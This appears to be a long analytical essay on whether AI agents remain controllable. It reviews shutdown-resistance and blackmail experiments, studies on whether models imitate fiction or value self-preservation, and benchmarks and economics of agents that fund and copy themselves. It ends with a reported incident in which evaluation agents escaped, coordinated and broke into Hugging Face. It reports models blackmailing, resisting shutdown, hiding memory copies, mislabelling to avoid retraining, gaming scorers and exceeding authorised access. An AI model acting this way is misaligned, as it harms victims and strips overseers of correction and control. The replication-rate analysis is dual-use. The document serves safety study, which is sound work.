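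A reader of the DeepMind post objected that "ambiguity" was the wrong explanation. The reader argued that the models had worked out that a shutdown would stop them from finishing their task, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, and had then given more weight to an explicit order. Developers cannot write such an order for every harmful shortcut an agent might find. One of the researchers replied that a model may resist shutdown because it would prevent the model from finishing its current task, or because training has given the model a general tendency to preserve itself, and that the experiment provided no evidence of a general tendency.

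The reader is right that the theory doesn't require an AI to value survival for its own sake, since Omohundro's chess player doesn't either. But the thesis is more worrying if the instrumental reason to survive usually outweighs other considerations, and in these models a clear sentence outweighed it every time.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulated workplaces. In the best-known scenario, a model with access to a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and is having an affair. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. In a deliberately extreme version, a model could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

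Some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, even without any conflict over their assigned goal, and explicit warnings against such conduct did not reliably stop it. These two results make the study harder to dismiss than the maths test. But Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model few alternatives, so the 96% blackmail rate does not predict how often office software will blackmail its users.

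### The comparison with ape language

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and her admirers took this as evidence that she could compose new phrases. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded his own chimpanzee's sessions and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

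In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argued that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, was repeating these mistakes. They work at the UK government's AI Security Institute and said they wanted better evidence because they took the risk seriously.

Their first complaint was about anecdotes. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described the model deceiving a hired worker into solving a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeated the story often left out that a researcher had suggested hiring the worker and operated the browser for the model. The best answer to this complaint is to run a large number of tests. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) ran 63,000 shutdown tests on seven models and gave margins of error for its rates.

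Summerfield and colleagues also objected to the lack of controls. A model might waver if it were told to recommend one dessert but also given information that another is better. Nobody would consider that a threat to humanity, but many shutdown tests have the same structure. The DeepMind version in which the shutdown comes after the task is the kind of control they had in mind.

Another problem was that many scenarios used leading prompts, which told the model to pursue its goal at all costs. Fortune (2026) reports that when a Google DeepMind team later tested models without such language, scheming and sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing. The team also found that businesses almost never use such language in their prompts. Biyani and colleagues avoided leading prompts by starting from ordinary programming work, including recorded sessions with real developers, and inserting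 a request to stop. Outside judges found the tests made from real sessions much harder to recognise as tests.

Finally, Summerfield and colleagues criticised the habit of writing that models "understand" they are scheming or are "willing" to do harm. A model may be playing a role, so acting harmfully doesn't show that it wants to do harm. Biyani and colleagues record the reasons a model gives for carrying on without treating them as its real motives. Other recent papers still discuss a model's own motivation without this caution.

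### Finishing the task, playing a part or wanting to live

There are three main explanations for why a model might resist shutdown. It may be trying to finish the task, it may be imitating the AIs it has read about in stories, or it may value its own survival. Each explanation predicts different behavior when researchers change the experimental conditions.

If a model resists shutdown only to finish its task, it should stop resisting once the task is done or a clear order takes priority over the task. DeepMind's results match this prediction. The reasoning that models wrote out in the blackmail test often fits this explanation too. One model, whose assigned goal was to serve American interests, argued that it could not do so if it were decommissioned. The explanation fits least well with the version of Anthropic's test in which the model's goal was not under threat.

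Imitation better explains the version in which a model facing replacement happens to find a compromising email, because similar situations appear often in fiction. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, reports two tests of this idea. In the first, which used a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, perhaps because its training had less effect outside its usual character. In the second, training a model on invented stories about AIs that behave well, none of them written to be about blackmail, was enough to make it misbehave significantly less.

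This is good evidence that imitation contributes, but that is little comfort, because blackmail does just as much harm if the AI was only playing a role (The Next Web, 2026).

Self-preservation is the hardest explanation to isolate, because staying on also helps a model finish its task. *Existential Indifference* describes the most promising design, a 2026 benchmark in which a model decides whether to replace one AI system with another. Sometimes the model is the system in use, and sometimes it is the candidate to replace it. If the model invents drawbacks of switching when it could be replaced, but dismisses the same drawbacks when it would be the replacement, the bias is hard to attribute to an unfinished task. The model could still have learned the bias from stories, in which AIs usually want to live.

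Training can produce a model that argues for its own survival. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers deliberately trained models to treat their continued operation as worth preserving, then tested them in 36 new scenarios. One conversation that scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation contained clear arguments against shutdown, but no refusal or deception. A model may therefore argue against shutdown and still let people shut it down. For human control, whether it allows shutdown matters much more than whether it objects.

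A study from Berkeley and Santa Cruz fits none of the three explanations well. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) reports that the researchers gave seven models orders that would lead to the shutdown of another AI, and that models defied the orders to protect it. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the prompts did not stress completing a task. The models were not protecting themselves either. The researchers suggested to Fortune (2026) that the models might have learned the pattern from human behaviour, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. If the aversion is real, an AI that people rely on to switch off another might refuse, and tests of self-preservation would not reveal this risk.

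### The 2026 measurements

Biyani, Thornley and colleagues tried to remove another source of confusion: an agent told to stop cannot always know whether the message comes from its operator or an attacker. They gave each model a way to check the operator's digital signature. Each model faced six kinds of stop request at ten points in each of 150 tasks or recorded sessions. Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on the recorded developer sessions.

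The researchers also ran a smaller test without the signature check, with 300 responses per model on each set of programming tasks. In a third test, they hid 32 fake stop requests per model in files or query results that the model would read. The right response to these was to carry on. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, the set of tasks with the most resistance.

| Model | Did not stop, could check the request | Did not stop, could not check | Stopped for a fake request |
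| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The 23% rate of resistance for Anthropic's Fable 5 is less alarming alongside its other results. It always stopped when it could check the request and almost never fell for a fake, which suggests that it was mostly being suspicious. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted less, but a stranger could usually stop it with a line of text in a file. A low rate of resistance is not good in itself, and developers who train for it without providing a way to verify requests may get an agent that anyone can switch off.

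In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request to stop was genuine. The most common reason models gave in these cases was that the task came first. When Kimi K3 received a budget warning with an instruction to stop immediately, it wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out, which seems more like an attempt to finish the task than to avoid shutdown. The plain request "Stop now, please", which doesn't mention termination, produced the most resistance in the developers' sessions. That also favours task completion over survival as the explanation, although on other tasks a scheduled shutdown produced more resistance than the plain request.

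Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned but did not control, found that the model interfered with its shutdown in 40% of relevant cases without added guardrails and in 12% with them. Biyani and colleagues never found more than 8.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro in their main tests, but they tested different situations and possibly a different version of the model. Concordia AI warns that the model often showed signs of recognising this kind of test, so the 40% may not reflect what it would do in real use.

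Early evidence suggested that more capable models might resist shutdown more. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals, and that more training on human feedback increased models' stated wish to avoid shutdown. Both findings came from answers to questionnaires. In Palisade's study, the most capable models also resisted the most.

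By 2026 the pattern no longer held. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, two of the most capable of the seven models in the table, had the lowest rates when they could check the request. Concordia AI found a rate of 40% in a model whose dangerous capabilities were below those of the best models it tested. Nobody has given the same test to every generation of models, so we can't say that resistance fell from 95% to nearly zero. But capability alone doesn't determine the rate, and differences in training and in the situation seem to matter more.

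There is much less direct evidence on whether models seek power, because researchers often treat resistance to shutdown as a stand-in for it. Summerfield and colleagues discuss one study in which o3, playing chess against a very strong program, tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, while DeepSeek R1 cheated in 8%. This shows that the models sometimes break rules to win a game, but not that they seek power that would last beyond it. An experiment that showed this would have to offer a model more resources or authority than its task could use.

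### How far training carries over

Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models, which were used in the blackmail study, consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and included no examples of an AI using tools on its own. Kutasov and colleagues think the models therefore relied on what they had learned from the text they were first trained on. The researchers tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured its average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

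Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining temptations very like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasoning about why the AI declined, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. The best results came from conversations in which the *user* faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. A small set of these worked as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times as large, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Without a final step in which Claude revised its answers to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave, misbehaviour was 19%.

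In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. This result matters for the claim that a highly capable AI would become sovereign by default, because the training material looked nothing like the tests. Developers can evidently teach a model something broader than a list of forbidden acts.

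A low score on the blackmail test is less reassuring when the model was trained on similar scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of only two released models that Anthropic trained this way, scored near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training. The Next Web reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test. But a model can score zero because it recognises the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test.

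Lynch and colleagues also searched for new failures in current models. In one scenario, a research agent objects to an experiment that it thinks will remove another model's ability to withdraw consent. Across 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered 19 times and concealed it 11 times. Kimi K2.6 concealed an unauthorised action once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs, although many openly interfered without permission. In a single simulated shutdown, Gemini kept a secret copy of its memory files after its operator had asked it to remove a public one. Because the researchers deliberately looked for such cases and adapted the scenarios to particular models, the rates cannot be used to rank developers.

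Their most informative experiment includes the control that Summerfield and colleagues wanted. They asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. The other AI had always refused on moral grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74% of 90 judgements. When the researchers reversed the consequence and changed nothing else, it was wrong in 3%. Several Claude models still gave some wrong labels when they could decline to answer.

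Models in Opus 4.8's family no longer blackmail anyone in Anthropic's tests. Opus 4.8's false labels seem to come from moral conviction, since most of the refusals concerned mass surveillance or experiments meant to distress AI systems. This motive is more sympathetic than self-preservation, but it leads to the problem that the off-switch game predicts for an agent that is confident it knows better. Training a model to reason well about ethics may make it more willing to accept correction or more certain that it should refuse, and developers can't tell which from a test that only threatens to switch it off.

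## Tests of whether an AI can pay for and copy itself

A model that resists shutdown still needs a machine to run on and money to pay for it. The second controllability assumption is that an AI depends on people for both. Researchers have tested whether models can do some of the steps needed to get these on their own, and a few enthusiasts have released agents with their own wallets.

### Four levels of independence

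Qu and colleagues describe four levels on the way to a self-sovereign agent. At each level it gets harder for any one person or company to stop the agent.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks using accounts and compute that a sponsor supplies | The sponsor ends the process or cancels the accounts |
| 2. Self-funding | Holds money and earns at least as much as it spends | The company that hosts it switches off the machine, however much money the agent has |
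| 3. Replicating | Starts copies on other machines and passes on its keys and memory | People remove copies faster than new ones start |
| 4. Adaptive | Also changes its methods and code when platforms ban it or markets shift | Many parties acting together, against an agent that keeps changing tactics |

An agent can run unattended for a long time and still be at the first level. *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026) is a blog post by an AI agent that maintains its own website and restarts itself after failures. The agent runs on a server in somebody's house, and the owner pays the electricity bill.

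In April 2026, Qu and colleagues knew of no fully self-sovereign agent, but they argued that the parts already existed and that someone could soon combine them. Their argument depends on two conditions, one about money and one about copying.

### Breaking even

An agent reaches the second level when its expected revenue over some period covers its operating costs:

$$\mathbb{E}[R]\geq C$$

Here $R$ is the agent's revenue, and $C$ is the total cost of running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees, and redoing failed work.

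Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a different system whose developer put its running cost at about $1 an hour, or $168 a week. An agent with the first system's income and the second system's costs would have about $32 a week left to pay for everything the hourly figure leaves out. If it had to redo a fifth of its work, its running cost would rise to $201.60 and it would lose money.

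This is weak evidence that agents can already support themselves, since nobody has shown a single system with both figures. But if the agent could earn the same $200 in 40 hours and suspend itself for the rest of the week, it would spend only $40. Qu and colleagues similarly reply to sceptics that an agent can survive on one narrow kind of work, or on occasional profits, without being good at most jobs.

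They also found no comprehensive benchmark that measures both what an agent earns and what it spends. The closest they cite is the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on complete freelance projects such as 3D animation, game development and architectural design. They quote a success rate of 2.5%, which means an agent would have to attempt 40 projects, on average, to complete one. If each attempt cost $5, the agent would need to earn $200 from the completed project to break even. At a 25% success rate, it would need to earn $20. Few clients would keep hiring a freelancer who failed as often as the 2.5% rate implies.

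The 2.5% figure is from October 2025 and predates all of today's leading models, so it doesn't show what an agent could earn now. Still, modest gains in reliability could matter a lot to an agent's finances, since raising the success rate from 2.5% to 25% cuts the cost of each success by 90%. The index also covers whole projects in difficult fields, and an agent choosing its own work would pick something easier.

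Cheaper models reduce the agent's costs, but also its competitors'. If anyone can run a similar agent for half the price, the pay for writing blog posts will probably fall too. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for steady revenue might discover that crime pays better and drift into illegal work its developer never intended. They think good alignment training would make this less likely but wouldn't rule it out.

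### Copying faster than people remove the copies

A solvent agent on a single machine is still easy to stop. Qu and colleagues' condition for reaching the third level is that new copies start faster than people take old ones down:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}}>\lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

If both rates stay constant, a population that starts with $N_0$ copies grows or shrinks exponentially:

$$N(t)=N_0\,e^{(\lambda_{\text{spawn}}-\lambda_{\text{takedown}})\,t}$$

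Suppose each copy starts 0.3 new copies a day and people remove 0.2 of the existing copies a day. The population grows at a rate of 0.1 a day and doubles in about seven days, so 100 copies become about 2,000 in a month. If people raise the removal rate to 0.4, the population halves about every seven days, so 100 copies become about five in a month. People therefore don't need to find every copy at once if they can keep up the higher rate.

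A population that meets the condition can still die out by chance while it is small. If each copy's fate is independent of the others', the chance that a single copy's line eventually dies out is the removal rate divided by the copying rate, here 0.2/0.3, or two in three. With ten copies at the start, the chance that all their lines die out is below 2%. An early response is therefore far more effective than the same effort a few weeks later.

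The two conditions are also connected, because a copy costs money. Suppose setting one up costs $50, an invented figure. The agent with $32 a week to spare could then afford a new copy only every eleven days, or about 0.09 a day, and a removal rate of 0.2 a day would easily wipe out its line. To start 0.3 copies a day, it would need a surplus of $105 a week. An agent that barely breaks even therefore can't multiply quickly by honest means, though it could avoid the setup cost by stealing computing power.

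The formula treats each removal as a separate event, but copies often depend on the same thing. An agent consists of a model and a smaller program that gives the model instructions, memory and tools. The cheapest way to make another agent is to copy the program and keep renting the model from a company, which could cut off every copy at once. Copying the model's weights as well removes this dependence, but the agent then needs hardware that can run them, and the largest models need many specialised chips working together.

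An agent doesn't have to steal weights if it starts from an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to use. Dean Ball considers self-sovereign AI inevitable and suggests in *On the Loose* that people may therefore want more open-weight models for their own defence.

Copies may also share their money. Qu and colleagues expect many early developers to want a share of the profits, so they will either keep a common wallet with the copies or have each copy pay them a kind of tax. A developer who controls a common wallet can cut off the copies' funds by emptying it. Copies with their own wallets are harder to stop, but the developer earns nothing from them, so mainly experimenters and people with a cause would release them.

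In response to the objection that cloud companies and governments will prevent self-sovereign agents, Qu and colleagues say that central control affects how common such agents become, not whether they exist. That is probably right, and it is enough for the argument's third premise. But a few dozen copies that earn just enough from blog posts to keep running would need far more income and many more machines before they could cause trouble for a government.

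### What the replication tests measured

The most thorough tests of these abilities are in *RepliBench*, a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It divides autonomous replication into four parts: getting resources, copying model weights out of a protected system, setting up on new compute, and staying there for a long time. It contains 86 tasks in 20 groups. One group, Recursive Replication, tests whether an agent can deploy a copy of itself across a network of machines and whether the copy can then do the same, since otherwise the original would have to make every copy itself.

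In the published results, five leading models succeeded at many of the tasks involved in self-replication and were improving rapidly, but did not pose a credible threat of replicating themselves. They did well at dealing with companies that rent out compute but struggled to install themselves on it and keep their access.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, included results from that summer for five unnamed models, the best it had tested. The models were again best at the early stages, obtaining money and compute, and weaker at the later ones. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* said that self-replication skills overall were improving fast.

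This weakens the assumption that AI depends on people for money and machines. The agent gets past the first step, where it needs a customer or someone to rent it machines, and fails later, at the engineering. Developers of long-running agents are working hardest to improve that part, for ordinary commercial reasons.

A score on separate components is hard to convert into a chance of success at the whole job. TakeOverBench, which tracks *RepliBench* results, lists a score of 68% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. If an agent had a 68% chance of passing each of four stages, it would pass all four about 21% of the time. With ten independent attempts, it would succeed at least once about 91% of the time. Neither number is a forecast, because failures may not be independent. A model that always loses access to its servers after a day would fail all ten attempts for the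 same reason, and AISI's results suggest that failures did cluster at particular stages.

Another benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), tested open-weight and proprietary models and found "significant obstacles" to persistent self-replication. Models lost track of earlier context, and groups of agents made poor decisions together. Qu and colleagues describe a related weakness in long commercial projects, where an agent builds on its own earlier output, so a small early error can ruin everything after it.

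Both benchmarks are now old. According to TakeOverBench, its RepliBench scores have not been updated for 13 months, and the leading models of late 2026 can work on their own for far longer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet could. In *AI models are approaching the ability to replicate autonomously*, Hetzscholdt (October 2026) wrote that models were getting close to spreading on their own across cheap connected devices, but that nobody had yet shown fully independent replication.

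The tests also differ from real conditions in ways that more recent scores wouldn't fix. RepliBench includes tasks on passing identity checks and evading detection, but AISI ran its evaluations in controlled, simplified environments. A real bank can change its checks after the first fraud, and a real hosting company has staff who investigate complaints. A test lasting hours or days also doesn't show whether an agent could keep a business going for a year. In other ways, the tests could understate an agent's chances, because a model in a test usually works alone, whereas an escaped agent might have help from someone who wanted it to succeed.

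AISI cautions that a perfect score on RepliBench would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to without instructions. The researchers tell the model to attempt each task, so RepliBench measures only capability, whereas the shutdown experiments mostly measured motive. Nobody has tested both by giving a capable model an ordinary job and a realistic chance to copy itself, without suggesting that it should.

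### Agents that their owners cannot recall

Some developers have already put agents where even the developers cannot easily switch them off. A blockchain is a public record that thousands of independent computers each keep and check. Programs on it, called smart contracts, run as written, and their authors can't withdraw them. An agent can keep its money on a blockchain and the keys to that money in a sealed part of a processor, where even the person who deployed the agent can't extract them. The decentralised-AI paper *Sovereign Agents* attributes the agent's resistance to human override to this infrastructure.

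Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, compare an AI agent's finances to a metabolism. The agent trades or sells services and spends what it earns on the computing that keeps it running. If the money runs out, the agent freezes, but anyone can restart it by sending it funds, even decades later.

The best-documented example is Spore.fun, which began in 2024. Its agents held their own wallets and social-media accounts, issued cryptocurrency tokens to fund themselves, and bred successors. Some lines survived and others died out under real market pressure. The agents found ways to exploit the platform's trading rules, and attackers planted false material in their memories. After exposure to social media, the agents came to express quite different ideologies. The run ended after five generations, without the continuing evolution its observers had hoped for.

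Other agents have made more money. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social-media account and a wallet, became a crypto millionaire. However, most such agents depend on a single source of income, usually meme coins, which are tokens whose price depends on trends and jokes. Qu and colleagues consider this fragile because one change in a platform's policy can end that income. The agents can spend without anyone's permission, but they still depend on enough people buying what they issue.

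Hu and Fangting are more worried about agents whose owner dies or loses the keys. Nothing on the blockchain records the change, so the agent goes on trading with nobody to correct it. They call such agents feral, after domestic animals that establish themselves in the wild. Much of their paper is deliberate fiction, including a technical standard dated 2035 that requires every agent to have a human heir. In the paper, one agent evades this rule by inventing an owner and inheriting itself.

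Their point about drift doesn't depend on the fiction. If many abandoned agents change over time, through new models, altered code or accumulated memories, those that happen to spend their money on staying alive will be the ones that survive. Agents could then behave as though they valued survival without being trained to or reasoning their way to it, as Omohundro's chess player does. This would be a separate reason to accept the argument's second premise. But it requires many generations of agents that can copy themselves reliably, and Spore.fun's five generations were too few to test it.

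The infrastructure protects the agent's money better than the agent itself, because the model still has to run on somebody's chips. Hu and Fangting list several ways people could isolate an agent they can't delete. Websites could stop listing it, issuers of dollar-backed cryptocurrencies could freeze its funds, and data services could refuse to supply it with information from outside the blockchain. People also have some control over the blockchain itself. In 2016, they halted a program called The DAO by getting a whole network to adopt a disputed change to its software. Hu and Fangting reasonably take this as a sign of how hard it is to stop even one program, but it also shows that enough determined users can do it.

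COAI describes a newer attempt, Automaton, an open-source project for an agent that earns its running costs, modifies its own code and creates "child" agents when it can afford to. The children inherit its constitution but develop their own survival strategies. The project's slogan is that an agent which cannot pay stops existing. Under that rule, Automaton would directly test the break-even condition, but a description of its design is not evidence that it makes money.

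### The CNAS pathway

In November 2026, the Washington think tank CNAS published *Sovereign Agents*, its own account of how such an agent might develop, by Ben Hayum with Janet Egan and Caleb Withers. The paper also covers a change in the agent's goals, which the tests of money and copying leave out.

As Hermes summarises it, the CNAS report separates persistent agents from sovereign ones. Both operate outside human control, but a persistent agent is still pursuing a fixed task that could end, while a sovereign agent pursues its own survival indefinitely. The report lists seven capabilities. An agent has minimal sovereignty if it can sustain its own hosting and revise its own directives. It reaches expanded sovereignty by adding the other five:

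- acquiring resources
- growing a distributed population
- coordinating with other agents
- resisting shutdown
- improving itself

Qu and colleagues, by contrast, assume an agent that keeps whatever high-level objective its developer gave it, such as earning steady revenue, and changes only its methods. They do this to keep the analysis manageable, and they say that agents that rewrite their own objectives would raise different, poorly understood problems. By their definition, an agent that forever pursued its developer's goal of making money could be fully self-sovereign, whereas CNAS would also require it to be able to change its own objective.

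CNAS's distinction between persistent and sovereign agents fits the shutdown experiments quite well, because most of the resistance came from models trying to finish a task, as a persistent agent would. Such an agent might cause serious damage while it works, but it has no obvious reason to continue once the task is over. However, a developer could assign a task that never finishes, such as running a profitable business, and the agent might then keep going without needing to revise its directives.

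The later capabilities on the list are also less certain. RepliBench gives some evidence about acquiring resources and sustaining hosting. On Spore.fun, agents bred successors with considerable help from the platform. There is much less evidence that an escaped agent could coordinate a large population while improving itself and resisting attempts to remove it. CNAS nevertheless predicts, "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon." That may well be true of minimal sovereignty, but even an agent with all seven capabilities would be what Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign, and none of those capabilities would give it authority over a state.

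CNAS recommends that AI companies name sovereign agents in their safety frameworks and test for them. At least one company has instead given autonomous replication less weight. Live in the Future reports that this capability would once have triggered Anthropic's second-strictest safety tier, but that the company reduced it to a checkpoint in late 2024 and removed it from that tier's thresholds in February 2026.

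## Incidents in which AI agents left their limits

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their actions after the break-in are evidence about their motives. The time people took to notice is relevant to the third controllability assumption, that people will notice an escape in time.

### The attack on Hugging Face

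The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to use one specified flaw in a target program to retrieve a piece of secret data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It also left out the standing instructions and the automatic reviewer that restrain its commercial products. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these evaluations, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

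For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. There were far too many records for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They warn that its summaries may have been too charitable to the agents.

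OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. Roughly 700 of those agents later attacked Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents reached the public internet on 8 July and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers and took full control of at least one machine. In under 13 hours they went from initial access to one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the company's public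 models and datasets.

Other agents attacked OpenAI itself, and by 19 July they had administrator access to part of its research infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that they could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool.

### Who noticed, and when

Staff at OpenAI saw signs of trouble on four occasions.

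| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents on the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security alert about agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
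| 5 July | An internal service had crashed under the agents' activity, and agents had taken administrator control of it | They took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security alert about unusual use of credentials | They began stopping the evaluations, and the next day connected the agents to Hugging Face |

On 27 June the monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff correctly identified the source of the activity but let the run continue. A test of hacking ability is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking, which may have made the alert easier to dismiss. Stopping that run would not have been enough to prevent the attack, because OpenAI launched the agents responsible on or after 7 July. Staff would also have had to work out what the alert meant for the next run.

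Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, when its system for sorting security alerts with language models flagged the attack. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, about two days after they first extracted data from its servers. When it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it didn't know whose model was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, criticised OpenAI's monitoring as inadequate and noted that the next victim could be a bank or a hospital. Many banks and hospitals would probably be slower than Hugging Face to recognise an attack by AI agents.

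The victim therefore took about two days to respond, and the agents' owner took nine days from the start of the intrusion to realise that its agents were involved. Both were too slow to prevent an attack that spread in only 13 hours. But people still had time to regain control, because the agents depended on OpenAI's computers throughout. A nine-day delay would matter much more if the agents were copying themselves. In nine days, a population that doubles every week would grow to about 2.4 times its original size, and one that doubles every day would grow to about 500 times.

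Luck also helped to end the attack. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators METR had identified. METR doesn't know why, but thinks some outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face then locked out the rest. After OpenAI realised what had happened, it removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and blocked the evaluation from running. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down every workload that used the research model's family, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

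Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which helped it analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. This supports Ball's suggestion that people may want open-weight models for their own defence.

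OpenAI now requires monitors to read the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the run continued unless someone saw a reason to stop it. OpenAI has also delayed its largest planned training run and tightened the isolation of its test environments. It hopes eventually to shut down dangerous activity automatically.

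OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the company improved those monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may do less well in a different one. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Why the agents did it

Some ExploitGym tasks may be impossible. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to join the board.

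Their training had encouraged this. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes earned rewards in training after getting round a missing or broken tool in unintended ways. One agent, which had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. Such behaviour became more common during training.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, but METR found that the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task within hours of finding one another. They believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags, without attacking anyone.

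METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| A broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
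| Helping other agents | 21 |

The third row is good evidence for instrumental convergence outside the laboratory. Most of these agents wanted access that might be useful, sometimes without knowing what for. One coordinator of the attack hoped that Hugging Face's logs might contain something new and that it could "help broader ecosystem". In Thorstad's terms, this is Goal Pursuit as well as Goal Realization, because the agents had a use for the means and also tried to get them.

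The agents often knew that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged this but reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. A few agents refused to join. One agent suggested emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, but another vetoed the idea as social engineering.

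None of the agents told a human, so a company that relied on its agents to report one another would not have learned about the incidents. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered telling a human. One agent remarked that reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

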